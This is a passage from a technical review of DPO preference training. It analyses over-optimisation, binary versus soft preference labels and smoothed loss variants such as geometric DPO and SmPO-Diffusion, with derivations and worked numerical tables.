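The gap can be infinite however rarely the model produces the winner. Fisch and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a model minimises the DPO loss if the total probability of all the losers tends to zero and every winner keeps a probability above zero, even a tiny one. The minimisers therefore include models that almost never produce the good outputs in the data and instead produce outputs that no judge has seen.

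The reason is that multiplying the probabilities of the winner and the loser by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, as Jiang, Huang and Wei note in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2024). Suppose there are three possible outputs, the reference model produces each one a third of the time, and only two of them appear in the data. With β = 1, the following two models have the same loss.

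| | Winner | Loser | Unseen output | h | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| Model B | 0.99% | 0.001% | 99.01% | 6.9 | 0.001 |

Training may not reach a bad minimum even if one exists, so Fisch and colleagues also study how training changes a very simple model that picks each word independently, ignoring order and context. They prove that an upper bound on the winner's probability falls during training, and that probability moves towards texts that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the winner from the loser.

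For example, a model might have a vocabulary of three words, "good", "bad" and "summary", which start out equally likely. The winner is "good summary" and the loser is "bad summary". "Summary" appears in both, so its score does not change. Training raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount. With β = 1, the probabilities of three two-word texts change as follows.

| h | "good summary" | "bad summary" | "good good" |
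|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 16% | 2% | 44% |
| 6 | 4.5% | 0.01% | 90% |

The winner's probability rises at first. Then "good good" overtakes it, although it appears in no comparison, and the DPO loss falls throughout. A real language model takes context into account and would not fail so crudely, but it shares parameters between texts, so training can still shift probability to texts outside the data.

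However, a fall in the winner's probability is not always a bad sign. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that developers usually train the reference model on the winning outputs before DPO. The winner's average log-ratio is then roughly the negative of the KL divergence of the new model from the reference, so almost any change to the model makes it negative. In their experiments, quality rose at first as the winners became less probable and declined only beyond a certain point.

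In other settings, the winner's probability has been a useful warning of overfitting. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations for models that use software tools to complete tasks. One configuration overfitted so badly that its score on the banking tasks fell to 0.01. Checking whether correct responses had become more probable than under the reference model was a better way to choose a version than measuring the gap between correct and incorrect responses.

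### One label or many

If binary labels were the whole problem, collecting more of them would not help. In fact it does. Suppose a share p of people choose the first output in a pair, and each person's choice enters the data as a separate binary label. Writing h for the implicit reward gap in favour of the first output, the average DPO loss is

L(h) = −p · log σ(h) − (1 − p) · log σ(−h).

Its derivative is σ(h) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(h) = p, or

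h = ln(p / (1 − p)).

For a pair whose labels split 70:30, the best gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At that gap, 70% of the labels push it up with a weight of 0.3 and the other 30% push it down with a weight of 0.7, so the two balance. More generally, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that, given the true distribution of labels, the best gap is infinite only for a pair on which everyone agrees.

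If the data include the dissenting votes, ordinary DPO with binary labels stops where the model's implied preference probability matches the share of votes. β then again controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. With a 70/30 vote split, the log-ratios differ by 8.5 at the optimum when β = 0.1, and by only 1.7 when β = 0.5.

Over-optimisation comes from having too few votes per pair. If 70% of people prefer one response and 30% prefer the other, three votes are unanimous 37% of the time, and ten votes 3% of the time. Training on the same vote again does not add a vote, because it repeats the first person's choice.

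Parameters shared between pairs can make up for some of the missing votes. Suppose the network represents ten pairs in nearly the same way, and seven of their labels favour the more detailed reply. If the network cannot distinguish the pairs, it must give them all the same gap, and the best common value is again 0.85. If it can distinguish them, further training may fit each label separately. The amount of averaging depends on the network, the variety of the data and the length of training.

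Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested the effect of repeated labels directly, but in image classification, not DPO. They used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures that many people had sorted into ten classes. They trained one network on soft labels, meaning the full distribution of votes for each picture. They trained another on a single class per picture, drawn at random from the votes and redrawn at the start of every epoch (a complete pass through the training data). They prove that the two methods have the same objective on average, and that the random draws only add variation to the gradient.

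| Training labels | Error in predicting the votes (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.510 |
| One label, redrawn every epoch | 0.505 |
| Majority vote, fixed | 0.728 |

The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. The damage came from keeping one label fixed. In a further test, the error rose from 0.503 with a new draw every epoch to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 when each draw was kept for 5, 10 and 50 epochs.

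When each picture had only five votes, redrawn binary labels had a lower error than soft labels (0.560 versus 0.586). A soft label computed from five votes is a poor estimate, and training on it repeats the same sampling error in every epoch. Smoothing methods could have the same problem, since their value depends on how accurate p̂ is.

These results apply only partly to DPO. The networks trained for 200 epochs, long enough to memorise labels, whereas most of the DPO experiments described below ran for one to four. The networks were also evaluated on how well they predicted people's votes, which is closer to measuring the accuracy of h than the quality of generated text.

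Repeated labels don't determine where the remaining probability goes, either. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three replies, where one label favours the first over the second and another favours the second over the first. If the reference model gives all three equal probability, the best gap between the first two is zero. A model that gives each of the first two replies half the time achieves this, but so does one that makes them equally rare and nearly always gives the third, for which there is no data.

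In the three-word example, training with a 70:30 label stops at h = 0.85. With β = 1, "good summary" then has a probability of 15%, up from 11%. With β = 0.1, reaching the same h requires a tenfold larger change in the scores, and the probability of "good summary" is only 1.4%. An accurate preference probability makes the target for h finite, but a badly chosen β can still ruin the result.

### Measuring over-optimisation

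Experiments are needed to show whether quality really falls, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) devised the usual way of measuring it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its replies, without using the gold model directly in training.

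The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted

R = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), beyond which further optimisation does harm. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier, as it did not raise the gold score that the model could reach at a given divergence.

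The gold model always marked the reply it scored higher as the winner, so quality fell even though the labels contained no disagreement. They only left out how far apart the two scores were. Gao and colleagues also show that if a proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed, the expected gold score keeps rising with the proxy score. Random error of this kind can make optimisation less effective, but only some other kind of error can make quality fall.

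DPO has no proxy reward model, so Rafailov and colleagues replaced the gold score with a win rate. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, seven values of β, and three losses: DPO, IPO (identity preference optimisation, proposed as a remedy by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). The losses treat a large gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses quite differently.

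| Method | Loss for a pair | Gap that minimises it |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(h) | None that is finite |
| IPO | (h − 1)² | h = 1 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − h) | Any h of 1 or more |

All three showed over-optimisation. As the models moved further from the reference, win rates rose to a peak and then declined. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted the results well. It had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence did about as well as the formula.

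Comparing losses gives the most useful evidence on whether the unlimited gap causes the decline in quality. SLiC behaved much like DPO even though its loss does not reward widening a gap beyond 1, so quality can fall without an incentive for infinite gaps. IPO was less prone to the problem and showed little or no decline with the largest model, possibly because its loss shrinks gaps that grow too large, whereas SLiC's only stops widening them. Limiting h therefore appears to help only if the loss also reduces gaps that exceed the limit.

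The smallest model showed over-optimisation almost at once and the largest was the most resistant. The memorisation argument would suggest the opposite, because a larger model should find it easier to fit every label separately. The smaller models relied more on simple features, particularly summary length, which explained more of the variation in their implicit rewards. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so length was not the only feature involved.

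The timing of the decline is also hard to attribute to fixed labels. With small values of β, most runs of the largest model reached their best win rate within the first quarter of an epoch. Nearly every pair is still new to the model at that stage, so binary labels can't have repeatedly increased the same gap. If 70% of people prefer the first output, a single label chosen by a random person produces, on average, the same update as a soft label of 0.7 in the same loss, though with more random variation. Accurate soft labels would probably not have prevented such an early decline unless reducing that variation was enough to do so.

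These curves rely on GPT-4's judgement and come mostly from a single task, though Rafailov and colleagues report similar trends for a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and for the Anthropic dialogues. Other experiments have since shown the same general pattern.

### Later evidence from training runs

Over-optimisation gets worse with more passes through the data, as expected with fixed labels. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on the same Reddit task for four epochs. By the second epoch of DPO, the model's win rate against the reference model had dropped well below 50%, meaning it was worse than before training. SquaredPO, a variant that measures departure from the reference differently, avoided this drop, and its advantage over DPO grew with each epoch.

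*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes weighting training examples to correct for the mismatch between the dataset and the model's current outputs. Over two epochs of the Reddit task, with outputs scored by a gold reward model, the model trained this way stayed much closer to the reference model and avoided the decline when β was small. Binary labels are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of over-optimisation.

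He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, provide more direct evidence about the mismatch. They trained a model on the Anthropic dialogues and tested it on held-out preference pairs and on its own replies. As the model moved away from the reference, it ordered more of the held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate of its replies peaked and then fell. A model that had merely memorised its training labels would probably not keep improving on new pairs. However, accuracy on held-out pairs depends only on whether h has the right sign, so it would not detect gaps that were in the right direction but far too large.

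He and colleagues attribute the decline to DPO learning only from a fixed set of outputs. RLHF evaluates replies that the current model writes, and their RLHF run showed no decline over the range they tested. But DPO had the higher win rate when both had moved the same small distance from the reference. Direct human labels seem to be the better guide near the reference model, but less reliable further away.

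The held-out loss is no better a signal for when to stop training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) finds that higher held-out loss went with better win rates, so stopping at the lowest loss selected an inferior version of the model. Rafailov and colleagues had likewise found no clear relation between loss and win rate for models of the same size. The held-out loss can rise because the model becomes overconfident about the pairs it orders wrongly. If its replies are improving at the same time, then excessive gaps can occur without a fall in quality in practice as well as in theory.

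### Failures that exact probabilities would not prevent

A model can become extreme even when people's preferences are known exactly. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, assume exact preference probabilities and study training in repeated rounds, where the model from one round supplies outputs for the next and may also become the new reference. They prove that IPO can still oscillate or collapse onto very few outputs, depending on how aggressive the updates are and how much of the data comes from the current model, and they find similar behaviour in DPO.

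Replacing the reference model between rounds of DPO can cause over-optimisation even if the gap learned in each round never exceeds its correct value. Suppose a model gives two replies equally often, 70% of people prefer the first, and β = 1. One round of DPO with exact probabilities raises the first reply's share from 50% to 70%. If this model becomes the reference for the next round, the log-odds rise by another 0.85. After five such rounds in total, the share is 98.6%.

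If the reference model is poor, however, the false certainty of a binary label can correct an error that an accurate label would leave in place. In the example from Yang and colleagues in the first section, the reference model favours the loser so strongly that training on the exact preference probability stops at h = 1, while the loser is still more likely than the winner. With a binary label, training continues past that point, and the winner overtakes the loser at h = 1.5. Yang and colleagues warn that the shrinking gradient may trap the model before then, but a pair at h = 1.5 still has more than a third of its initial weight in the gradient.

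## How smoothing changes the DPO objective

Geometric DPO and SmPO-Diffusion put the preference probability into the DPO loss by blending the likelihoods of the two outputs before comparing them. With p̂ = 0.7, they replace the winner's likelihood with a blend that is mostly the winner's and partly the loser's, and the loser's likelihood with the reverse. The blends are closer together than the original likelihoods, so the implicit reward gap h shrinks. Nearly everything else cancels, so the new loss differs from the original only by a factor k multiplying h.

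### The geometric average

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* replaces the likelihood of the winner with

π̄(y_w|x) = π(y_w|x)^p̂ · π(y_l|x)^(1−p̂) / Z_w

and the likelihood of the loser with its mirror image,

π̄(y_l|x) = π(y_w|x)^(1−p̂) · π(y_l|x)^p̂ / Z_l.

The reference model's likelihoods change in the same way. Z_w and Z_l are normalising terms, and the derivation below leaves them out for now.

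Let R_w be the winner's log-probability ratio to the reference model and R_l the loser's, so that h = β(R_w − R_l). Taking logarithms turns the exponents into multipliers, and the two log-ratios become

winner: p̂ · R_w + (1 − p̂) · R_l
loser: (1 − p̂) · R_w + p̂ · R_l.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves R_w with the coefficient p̂ − (1 − p̂) = 2p̂ − 1, and R_l with the same number negated. Multiplying by β gives

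β · (2p̂ − 1) · (R_w − R_l) = (2p̂ − 1)h,

and the loss for the pair is

L = −log σ((2p̂ − 1)h).

The smoothing factor is therefore k = 2p̂ − 1. A unanimous pair has k = 1, which gives ordinary DPO, and a 70:30 pair has k = 0.4. At p̂ = 0.5, k is zero and the pair has no effect on training.

For example, suppose the reference model gives both outputs a probability of 5%, the current model gives the winner 8% and the loser 2%, and β = 1. Then h = log 4 ≈ 1.39 and the DPO loss is 0.22. With p̂ = 0.7, the blended likelihoods are 5.3% and 3.0%. The logarithm of their ratio falls to 0.55 (0.4 × 1.39), and the loss rises to 0.45.

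The geometric loss differs from the average DPO loss over a 70:30 split of labels, which is lowest at h = 0.85. It has a single term and never swaps the winner and loser.

### The version with α and γ

Lu and colleagues use two numbers where geometric DPO uses one. In SmPO-Diffusion, the blended likelihood of the winning image is proportional to

p(winner)^α · p(loser)^(γ−α),

and that of the losing image to

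p(winner)^(γ−α) · p(loser)^α.

The same subtraction gives the winner's log-ratio a coefficient of α − (γ − α) = 2α − γ, so

L = −log σ((2α − γ)h).

When α = γ = 1, the exponent γ − α is zero, each blend contains only its own image, and the factor is 1, as in ordinary DPO.

Lu and colleagues call α the weighting factor and γ the sensitivity factor. They define α/γ as the probability that the winner is preferred and compute it with a reward model. Substituting α = γp̂ translates between the two notations.

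| | Geometric DPO | SmPO-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on an output in its own blend | p̂ | α = γp̂ |
| Exponent on the other output | 1 − p̂ | γ − α = γ(1 − p̂) |
| Smoothing factor, k | 2p̂ − 1 | 2α − γ = γ(2p̂ − 1) |
| Range of k | 0 to 1 | 0 to γ |

Geometric DPO is the case γ = 1. With any other γ, the exponents no longer add up to 1, so the blend is a geometric average raised to the power γ. Lu and colleagues fix γ at 10, which gives a pair with p̂ = 0.55 a k of 1. Its loss is then the same as in ordinary DPO with the same β, where the preference is treated as certain. More certain pairs have a larger k, so smoothing scales the gap by a different amount for each pair but does not always shrink it.

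For diffusion models, Lu and colleagues apply the factor k to the log-ratio of whole denoising paths. Since k is fixed for each pair and never negative, the loss remains convex in that log-ratio, and the upper bound used in Diffusion-DPO still holds. In terms of the denoising scores, the loss is −log σ(−kβ(s_w − s_l)). In the earlier example, where s_w = −0.010, s_l = 0.005 and β = 100, setting k = 0.4 raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.44.

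### The normalising terms

The blended likelihoods contain the terms Z_w and Z_l so that they add up to one. Restoring these terms changes the quantity inside σ from kh to

kh − β · [log(Z_w / Z_l) − log(Z_w,ref / Z_l,ref)],

where the last two terms belong to the reference model. The simple loss is exact only if the bracket is zero.

The bracket would be zero if every pair had the same p̂ and the sums ran over all ordered pairs of outputs. Each pair would then appear twice, once in each order, and Z_w would factorise into

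(Σ_y π(y|x)^p̂) · (Σ_y π(y|x)^(1−p̂)).

In the definition of geometric DPO, the sums cover only pairs with the preferred output first, and SmPO-Diffusion likewise sums over winners and losers. The product for a pair therefore appears in one order only, and Z_w and Z_l generally differ. If the sums covered pairs in both orders, Z_l would be the product of the same two sums in the opposite order, and the two terms would cancel.

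The difference can be large. Suppose people rank three outputs A, B, C, with p̂ = 0.7 for every pair and β = 1. The reference model makes them equally likely, and training has moved their probabilities to 60%, 30% and 10%. For A against B, h is 0.69 and kh is 0.28. Summing over the three preferred orderings gives Z_w = 1.05 and Z_l = 0.68, so the bracket is 0.44. The exact quantity inside σ is therefore 0.28 − 0.44 = −0.16, while the simple loss uses a positive value. With only two possible outputs, each sum has one term, so each blended likelihood equals 1 and the loss is log 2 whatever probabilities the model assigns.

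*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* treats the normalising terms as constants and ignores them, because sampling cannot estimate them precisely, and cites similar practice in reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues do the same. Ignoring the terms also requires the constants to cancel, because a constant left inside σ would change the weight of each pair. They cancel at the start of training, when the model and the reference are identical, but the approximation can become worse as the model moves away from the reference.

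This weakness is more in the derivation than in the loss, because the same loss follows without normalising terms if the averaging applies to rewards. Suppose a randomly chosen judge picks the winner with probability p̂. The output the judge picks has expected reward p̂ · r_w + (1 − p̂) · r_l, and the rejected output has expected reward (1 − p̂) · r_w + p̂ · r_l. Their difference is (2p̂ − 1)(r_w − r_l). Replacing the rewards with DPO's log-ratio expression gives kh exactly, because the β · log Z(x) terms cancel as before. Comparing expected rewards is a design choice that doesn't follow from Bradley–Terry. Lu and colleagues similarly describe their blend as one regularisation option among others.

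### A separate β for each pair

Since h = β(R_w − R_l), the smoothed quantity kh equals (kβ)(R_w − R_l). The loss for a pair is therefore the ordinary DPO loss with kβ in place of β. With a base β of 0.3, a pair with p̂ = 0.95 has the same loss in geometric DPO as in ordinary DPO with β = 0.27. The equivalent β is 0.12 for p̂ = 0.7 and 0.03 for p̂ = 0.55.

Using a smaller β is a convenient way to implement the method, but it can mislead because, read literally, it would loosen the tie to the reference model on the pairs where people disagree most. These pairs have less influence at the start of training, as the gradient below shows, but their influence also takes longer to fade. In the example above, kh reaches 2 when the two log-ratios differ by 7 if p̂ = 0.95, and by 67 if p̂ = 0.55.

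Using a separate β for each pair generally doesn't correspond to a single RLHF objective. Suppose one prompt has three outputs, A, B and C, with k = 0.2 for the A–B pair and k = 0.9 for the B–C pair. Up to a constant, the implicit reward of B is its log-ratio multiplied by 0.2β in the first comparison and by 0.9β in the second. No single reward function and KL penalty produce both. The correspondence holds if each prompt has only one pair, because the penalty can vary between prompts.

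Khorasani and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their own method by using separate coefficients. One converts log-ratios into units of reward, and another controls how strength of preference enters the loss. Smoothing allows a similar reading, in which β stays fixed and k changes how noisy the comparison is. In the noise-scale model σ((r₁ − r₂)/q), the smoothing factor corresponds to q = 1/k, so a pair with p̂ = 0.7 has 2.5 times the noise of a pair with k = 1. This seems the better reading because β keeps a single meaning. However, it counts any low p̂ as noise, whether it comes from noisy judges or from a small difference in quality, because k depends only on p̂.

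Other methods adjust β during training without using preference probabilities. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces ε-DPO, which chooses β for each pair according to how the model's implied preference changes when β changes slightly. The paper criticises an earlier method, β-DPO, for adjusting β only once per batch, which makes the result depend heavily on batch size. Smoothing avoids this problem because each pair's factor k comes from its own label. However, if the labels are computed in advance, k stays fixed as the model learns.

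### The gradient and the larger base β

Differentiating −log σ(kh) gives

∇L = −β · k · σ(−kh) · (∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)).

The gradient for each pair has the same direction as in DPO, but its weight changes from σ(−h) to k · σ(−kh). The k outside σ reduces the weight proportionally, and the k inside makes the weight respond more slowly to changes in h.

| p̂ | k | Weight at h = −2 | Weight at h = 0 | Weight at h = 2 |
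|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.772 | 0.450 | 0.128 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.276 | 0.200 | 0.124 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.045 |

At the start of training, when h = 0, the weight is k/2, so an uncertain pair has much less influence than a certain one. The biggest reduction applies to pairs that the model orders wrongly, which DPO weights most heavily. By h = 2, a pair with p̂ = 0.7 has slightly more weight than one with a binary label, so smoothing does not always reduce the weight.

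If the base β stays the same, smoothing reduces the average pair's influence on training. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* describes this as training with a smaller β, equal to the base β times the average of 2p̂ − 1, and warns that very small gradients can leave the model stuck at a poor solution. It therefore raises the base β. On Plasma Plan, a dataset of plans for everyday tasks, the best tested base β was 0.3 for geometric DPO and 0.1 for DPO. The experiments used the same two values on the Anthropic dialogues, but 0.5 for both methods on Reddit summaries.

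Besides restoring the average, tripling the base β gives the more certain pairs a larger initial gradient than they have in DPO. With β at 0.3 in geometric DPO and 0.1 in DPO, these are the pairs with k above 1/3, or p̂ above about 0.67, and the rest start with a smaller gradient. The initial multiplier, including β, is 0.135 for p̂ = 0.95 and 0.015 for p̂ = 0.55, compared with 0.05 for every pair in DPO. The paper calls this implicit filtering, because the less certain pairs remain in the data but contribute little.

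The larger base β also complicates comparisons. If the values of p̂ were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the average k would be 0.5, so a base of 0.3 would give an average β of 0.15. Geometric DPO would then differ from DPO at 0.1 both in how it distributes weight among pairs and in its overall β. Trying several values of β for each method makes the comparison fairer, but it does not show which difference matters. Common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a uniform change in the size of the gradient, so with them a larger β works mainly through its place inside σ, where it makes the gradient from confident pairs shrink after a smaller change in the model.

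In SmPO-Diffusion, γ has the same role as the larger base. Since k = γ(2p̂ − 1), the loss depends on γ and β only through their product, so doubling either one changes the loss in the same way. Lu and colleagues nevertheless explain the two settings in opposite ways, suggesting that too large a γ over-optimises the reward model and that too large a β holds the model too close to the reference.

Lu and colleagues tested two settings in which γ and β have the same product, γ = 5 with β = 2,000 and γ = 10 with β = 1,000. Median scores from the PickScore reward model were close, at 21.94 and 21.98, but scores from another reward model, ImageReward, were 0.77 and 0.83. The learning rate may explain the difference. Lu and colleagues set it in inverse proportion to β, so if they kept to that rule, the second run had twice the learning rate of the first.

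### The same substitution in IPO and ROPO

The geometric average can also replace the likelihoods in other losses built on the same log-ratios. If d = R_w − R_l is the difference before multiplying by β, the IPO loss is (d − 1/(2β))². This is the earlier form (h − 1)² with β doubled in h, up to an overall scale.

Substituting kd for d in this loss would be a mistake. The target for d would rise from 1/(2β) to 1/(2βk), so the model would have to separate two outputs further the less people agreed about them. Geometric IPO (GIPO) instead has the loss

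(2p̂ − 1)² · (d − 1/(2β))².

This formula follows from conservative IPO, a version of IPO that already uses soft labels and whose target is k/(2β). Replacing d with kd in its loss gives both terms inside the square a factor of k, which comes out of the square as k².

| Loss | Formula | Target for d at p̂ = 0.7, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | (d − 1/(2β))² | 5 |
| IPO with kd in place of d | (kd − 1/(2β))² | 12.5 |
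| Conservative IPO | (d − k/(2β))² | 2 |
| GIPO | k²(d − 1/(2β))² | 5 |

GIPO therefore uses the preference probability twice, and the second use cancels the first's effect on the target. A pair with p̂ = 0.7 has the same target as a unanimous pair but 16% of its weight. If the network could fit every pair separately, GIPO and IPO would converge to the same model. The probabilities affect the result when pairs share parameters and their gradients conflict, or when training stops early.

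*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* compensates for the smaller gradients by halving β for GIPO and raising it for geometric DPO. In IPO, a smaller β increases the gradient on a pair, but it also increases the target margin.

ROPO (robust preference optimisation) starts from a different concern, that some labels are simply wrong. The pairs that weigh most in DPO, where the model and the label disagree, are also the most likely to be mislabelled. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, therefore add a second term to the loss. With a and c as positive constants, the loss is

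L = a · σ(−h) − c · log σ(h),

and the weight of a pair in the gradient is

σ(−h) · (c + a · σ(h)).

Liang and colleagues got their best results without artificial noise when a was 14 times c. At that setting, the weight peaks near h = 0 and falls to 27% of the peak by h = −5, where DPO's weight is close to its maximum. The full method also discards the pairs with the highest losses and samples replacements.

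Geometric ROPO (GROPO) changes only the loss, putting kh in place of h in both terms:

L = a · σ(−kh) − c · log σ(kh).

The weight becomes k · σ(−kh) · (c + a · σ(kh)). The paper that introduced GROPO has a minus sign before a in its gradient formulas for ROPO and GROPO, which contradicts its own losses and Liang and colleagues' derivation. With the paper's settings of a = 2 and c = 0.1, a minus sign would make the weight negative at h = 0, and training would lower the winner's probability. Training software normally computes gradients from the loss, so the error may not have affected the experiments.

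GROPO thus reduces a pair's weight both when people disagree about it and when the model's ranking contradicts its label. The first effect weakens the second, which partly defeats the purpose of ROPO. At p̂ = 0.6, k is 0.2, so h has to fall to −25 before ROPO's protection against wrong labels is as strong as it would be at −5 for a unanimous pair. The pairs with the least certain labels therefore get the least protection, although their weight is already small.

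## What happens to the loss when two outputs are almost equally liked

Smoothing differs most from ordinary DPO on pairs that people like almost equally. When p̂ = 0.5, the smoothing factor k is zero, so the gradient vanishes but the loss is −log σ(0) = ln 2, or about 0.693, whatever the implicit reward gap h. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* states in its abstract that the loss "would approach zero" as two responses come closer to being equally preferred. Lu and colleagues make the same claim for SmPO-Diffusion, but it does not follow from either paper's formula.

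### Loss and gradient near an even split

For geometric DPO, the loss for a pair is −log σ(kh) and its weight in the gradient is k · σ(−kh).

| p̂ | k | Loss at h = 0 | Loss at h = 2 | Loss at h = 5 | Weight at h = 0 | Weight at h = 2 | Weight at h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.474 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.038 |
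| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.371 | 0.127 | 0.200 | 0.124 | 0.048 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.153 | 0.011 | 0.450 | 0.128 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.007 |

If the model orders a pair correctly, the loss rises as people agree less. At h = 2, it is 0.13 for a unanimous pair and 0.60 for one with p̂ = 0.55. If the model orders the pair wrongly, the loss falls as people agree less, but never below ln 2 (about 0.69). At h = −2, it is 2.13 for a unanimous pair, 1.17 at p̂ = 0.7 and 0.80 at p̂ = 0.55. Lu and colleagues write that their loss "decreases further" when people find it harder to tell two images apart, but this is true only of pairs that the model orders wrongly.

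The claim holds for geometric IPO because k² multiplies its whole loss. The geometric ROPO loss tends to a different constant, about 1.07 at the settings in the paper that introduced it.

A constant loss does not harm training, which follows the gradient, but it matters to anyone who reads the loss values. If a fifth of the pairs in a dataset are exactly even, the average loss cannot fall below 0.14, however good the model becomes. A smoothed loss would also affect filters that discard the pairs with the highest losses, as the full ROPO method does. Once training had separated most pairs, the contested ones would have some of the highest losses even when the model ordered them correctly, so the filter would remove them as if they were mislabelled.

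The gradient behaves much more as intended in the two papers, at least at first, because a pair with p̂ = 0.55 starts with a tenth of the weight of a unanimous pair.

Smoothing also makes the weight fall more slowly as the gap widens. Between h = 0 and h = 5, the weight of a unanimous pair drops by almost 99%, while that of a pair with p̂ = 0.55 drops by only a quarter. At h = 5, the nearly even pair has more than five times the weight of the unanimous one. Among all pairs with a gap of 5, those with p̂ of about 0.63 have the greatest weight.

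### No finite gap is the target

The derivative of the smoothed loss with respect to h is −k · σ(−kh). For any p̂ above 0.5, this is negative at every finite h, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as it does with a binary label.

A label of 0.7 means that an estimated 70% of people prefer the winner, but training pushes the model's implied preference probability, σ(h), towards 100%. This probability reaches 70% at h = 0.85, where the smoothed loss has no minimum and the pair still has 83% of its initial weight. The estimate p̂ affects how fast the gap grows, but not where it ends up.

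Ordinary DPO stops at the right gap if the dataset contains the dissenting votes as separate binary labels. Geometric DPO never includes the dissenting label, but conservative DPO (cDPO) does, because it averages the loss under the given label with the loss under the reversed one. cDPO therefore has a finite target.

Geometric averaging still drives the difference in reward to infinity for every pair that is not exactly even, which undermines part of the argument for it. The paper that proposed it attributes DPO's over-optimisation to an objective with this same property. In the paper's experiments, the reward gap grew more slowly than under DPO, as a weaker initial gradient would lead us to expect over a run of limited length.

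### How a contested pair can overtake a unanimous one

The two effects of smoothing, a weaker start and a slower fade, work against each other over time. A simple calculation, derived from the formula rather than from experiments, shows which one is stronger.

As in the calculation for binary labels, suppose that each pair has a single free parameter of its own and that training follows the gradient at a constant rate. Let t be the training time multiplied by β². The gap then grows at the rate

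dh/dt = k / (1 + e^(kh)).

Moving the terms in h to one side gives (1 + e^(kh)) dh = k dt. Integrating from h = 0 at t = 0 and multiplying by k gives

kh + e^(kh) − 1 = k² · t.

With k = 1 this is the earlier formula for binary labels. Solving it for several values of p̂ gives the following gaps.

| t | p̂ = 1 | p̂ = 0.95 | p̂ = 0.7 | p̂ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
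| 10 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 22 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 12.6 | 21.8 |

The gap for a 70:30 pair initially grows at 40% of the speed of the gap for a unanimous pair. It catches up near h = 3, at t = 22, and then becomes wider because its gradient fades later. A 55:45 pair overtakes the unanimous pair at a gap of about 4.6, when t is about 105. For large t, the gap is roughly ln(k²t)/k, so the pairs on which people agree least eventually have the widest gaps, although their labels imply that they should have the narrowest.

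The formula also shows that nothing abrupt happens at p̂ = 0.5, although an exactly even pair never moves and any other pair eventually moves without limit. A unanimous pair reaches h = 1 at t = 2.7, a pair with p̂ = 0.55 at t = 20, and a pair with p̂ = 0.505 at t = 200. In a run of any realistic length, a pair that is close enough to even therefore barely moves.

A 70:30 pair overtakes a unanimous pair because k is inside the logistic function. If k only weighted the ordinary loss, giving −k · log σ(h), the solution would be h + e^h − 1 = kt, and the 70:30 pair would always stay behind, by about 0.9 in the long run. This loss would also actually approach zero for equally liked outputs, so it fits the two papers' description better than their own formulas do, but it still has no finite target for the gap.

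In SmPO-Diffusion, where γ is 10, k can be greater than 1. The gap for a 70:30 pair (k = 4) rises quickly and then almost stops growing, while the gap for a 51:49 pair (k = 0.2) continues to grow. If the same simple assumptions held for an image model, the gap at t = 22 would be 2.0 for the 51:49 pair and 1.5 for the 70:30 pair.

### Early stopping and shared parameters

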